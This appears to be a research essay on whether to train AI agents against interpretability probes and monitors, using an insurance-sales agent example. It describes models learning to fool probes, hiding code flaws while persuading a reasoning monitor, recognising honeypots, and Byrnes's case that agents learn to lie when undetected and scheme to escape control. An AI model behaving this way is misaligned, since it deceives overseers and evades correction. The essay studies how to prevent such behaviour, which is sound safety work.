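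Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts that a naive penalty teaches a model to fool the probe. It recommends "not fighting backprop", which means not blocking what the training data strongly pushes the model to learn. To reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, the company used as a reward a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the original model. It reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

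The company's later experiments with cheating and harmful answers mostly supported these conditions: detaching the penalty, freezing the reader, and checking the result afterwards with refitted monitors. But detaching the penalty did not protect the probes that Wong and colleagues used.

Nanda suggests that the same method might succeed in one case and fail in another because training generally takes the easiest route. A penalty can therefore work even if it's possible to evade, as long as satisfying it honestly is easier. Goodfire's Countdown model could earn the full reward honestly, without opening the forbidden file. The insurance agent gives up 3 units of task value by selling honestly, so it keeps gaining from any lie that its monitor misses.

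*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a study by Kaufmann and colleagues discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), makes a similar distinction for chains of thought. It classifies rewards for the reasoning by whether they conflict with the reward for the output. As the researchers had predicted, conflicting rewards made models harder to monitor. By analogy, penalising a norm-violation readout is most dangerous when breaking norms raises the reward for the output, which is also when developers would most want the penalty.

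*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests training on several different monitors and keeping others out of training. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide security flaws in code. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws, and when a second monitor read the reasoning as well, the model learned to persuade it that the code was harmless. When training used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed. Critic heads that share a trunk may be too alike to give this protection.

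Goodfire also proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas developers can run a slow, thorough examination once before release. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so training that defeats one may defeat others. It also says that nobody should use any of these ideas in a frontier model without extensive tests.

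A frozen reader would be harder to build for critic heads than for language models. A frozen language model can read any text that a newer version writes. But an agent with critic heads represents its plans in the features of its own trunk, which change as it learns, and an old copy of the trunk can't take those features as input. Like a monitor with its own trunk, an old copy that received only the agent's observations and actions would miss the agent's plans.

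Penalising a head that keeps learning amounts to repeatedly refitting a probe and training against it, which Nanda warned about. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model that has moved a concept once and left it easy to probe will probably do the same again. Nanda thinks the pressure builds with each round.

Another proposal, from *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, is that developers train on interpretability only after all capability training has finished, and evaluate the version of the model from before that step. This could suit a language model whose weights stay fixed after release, but it would not suit the brain-like agent Byrnes has in mind, because that agent never stops learning.

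### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Training only on outputs has its own dangers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores and the ratings that developers use to train chatbots are examples. He argues that such rewards will eventually make a brain-like AGI scheme, or pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

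The argument is that a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying. No supervisor catches every lie, so the agent learns the rule that fits all of its experience, "don't lie unless you can get away with it", instead of "don't lie".

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can predict when someone will catch it. Suppose an honest sale is worth 6 to the insurance agent, a lie is worth 9, and getting caught reduces the payoff by 5. If supervisors catch 90% of lies and the agent can't predict which, a lie is worth 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average, less than an honest sale. If the agent can identify the 10% of cases in which it would escape, it gains 3 more by lying than by being honest in each of them. Better detection makes those cases rarer but doesn't reduce the gain from lying in them.

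Byrnes expects a capable agent to make such predictions, so he rejects honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, as a cure. A prisoner whom guards catch and punish for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot later kills the guards and leaves the gate open. Similarly, an agent that falls for a honeypot learns to recognise honeypots. Byrnes still recommends them as a check.

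A commenter objected that supervisors only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and that AI assistants could help with that. Byrnes accepted that assistants might keep an agent under control, but he thinks even occasional rewards for breaking rules would be enough to make the agent want to break them if it were sure of escaping detection.

Byrnes says little about how developers should train on interpretability. He argues that human social and moral drives are not behaviourist, because the brain uses rudimentary interpretability to let beliefs affect reward. He admits that he does not explain in detail how his pessimistic argument would fail for such rewards. A commenter doubted that it would fail, since an agent could also learn to fake the internal sign of sincerity that the reward depends on. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that curiosity rewards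 depend on an agent's internal state without making the agent any safer.

He returns to the question in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He thinks Mowshowitz is right about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every harmful thought. He makes an exception for brain-like agents that learn beliefs and desires separately. For example, he claims that people get an innate reward from believing that a friend they can't see is happy, and an innate penalty from believing that the friend is suffering.

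This mechanism is not very reliable in people either. Byrnes suggests that some autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people overwhelming and have learned since childhood to avoid triggering them, for example by avoiding eye contact. In his account, they still understand that someone is angry, but the thought no longer produces the innate reaction. If he is right, a belief can stay accurate while its connection to the reward fades, and a critic head's readout could fade in the same way.

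Elsewhere, Byrnes describes a duality between motivation and interpretability. If developers can find a concept in an agent's world model, they can read it to learn what the agent is thinking, or attach a value to it to change what the agent wants. Concepts for the agent's own intentions are especially hard to find, because developers can't simply show the agent examples and see which features respond.

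Suppose developers find a feature that is active whenever the agent plans to lie. They could use it as an alarm, or as a penalty that makes lying unattractive to the agent even when nobody would notice. They would need the alarm less if the penalty worked, but if the penalty failed, the alarm might fail too, and they wouldn't find out that the agent was still planning to lie.

Developers don't have this choice with a critic head trained on complaints. Penalising its readout makes the reward depend on the agent's thoughts, so the reward is no longer behaviourist by Byrnes's definition. But the head has learned to predict complaints, so the penalty still applies only to lies that the agent expects customers to discover. To penalise lying itself, developers need a head trained on a signal that includes undiscovered lies, perhaps in simulations where they know which statements are false.

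### How much pressure each use applies

Developers have many options between training on a readout and ignoring it. The table lists them roughly from most to least pressure on the monitor.

| Use of the readout | What it changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Attached penalty | The agent's features and conduct | Every update |
| Detached penalty | Conduct directly, features indirectly | Every episode |
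| Dropping flagged episodes from training | What the agent learns from | Every episode |
| Choosing training methods by their readouts | The design of later agents | Once per run |
| Rejecting finished runs and starting afresh | Which agent people deploy | Once per run |
| Investigating an alarm and fixing its cause | The task, the reward or the supervision | Once per incident |

Steering by a readout doesn't fit neatly into this order. It trains nothing, but it affects every choice the agent makes.

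A single round of rejection can do only limited harm. If a fraction p of runs pass, no kind of run can become more than 1/p times as common among those that remain as it was before. With 80% passing, the limit is 1.25, which matches the rise from 2% to 2.5% in the earlier example. If developers base each new design on one that passed, these factors can multiply. Ten rounds at the same pass rate would allow about a ninefold increase, enough to take 2% to almost 19%. An attached penalty has no comparable limit, because it can create features and behaviour that no earlier run contained.

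An investigation can be better than all of these because it lets people fix the cause of an alarm instead of just changing the reading. Suppose a high complaints readout leads developers to find that the insurance agent is rewarded for every sale, even when the customer has been misinformed. Forbidding the particular lie that caused the alarm would leave the agent free to tell other lies. The developers could instead reward only sales to customers who still want the policy after an independent adviser has explained it, so that even lies the head can't detect would stop earning reward.

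*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a similar response for language models. A judge describes the misconduct in general terms, and developers derive a principle from the description and train the model to follow it. The post supports this more for careless work and cheating on tests than for scheming. It argues that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

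### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute is about two quantities. The first is h, the share of flagged runs that training would hide instead of fix. The second is the share of misaligned runs among those that would pass if developers kept the readout out of training and discarded the flagged runs. Training gives a better result than discarding only if h is smaller than the second.

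In the example with 78% sound runs, the second share was 2.5%, so training had to be almost perfect. Suppose instead that Byrnes is right about behaviourist rewards, and only 1% of runs are sound, 90% are misaligned and flagged, and 9% are misaligned and unflagged. If developers discard the flagged runs, 90% of the remaining runs are misaligned. If training on the readout fixed half of the flagged runs and hid the rest, 54% of all runs would be misaligned, which is better than 90% but still far too many to deploy safely. Two people could therefore agree about how often training hides misconduct and still disagree about whether to train on the readout, because they expect different shares of runs to be misaligned without that training.

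Mowshowitz expects h to be high whenever developers train directly on a monitor. Goodfire expects its conditions to keep h low, and Nanda wants more experiments to find out. Byrnes thinks the answer differs between language models and agents that learn beliefs and desires separately.

Schoen and Nanda also disagree about how companies will behave. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thought that frontier companies wouldn't adopt such a method without a large benefit, because changing their training software would be too much trouble. A commenter estimated that the change would take a few days.
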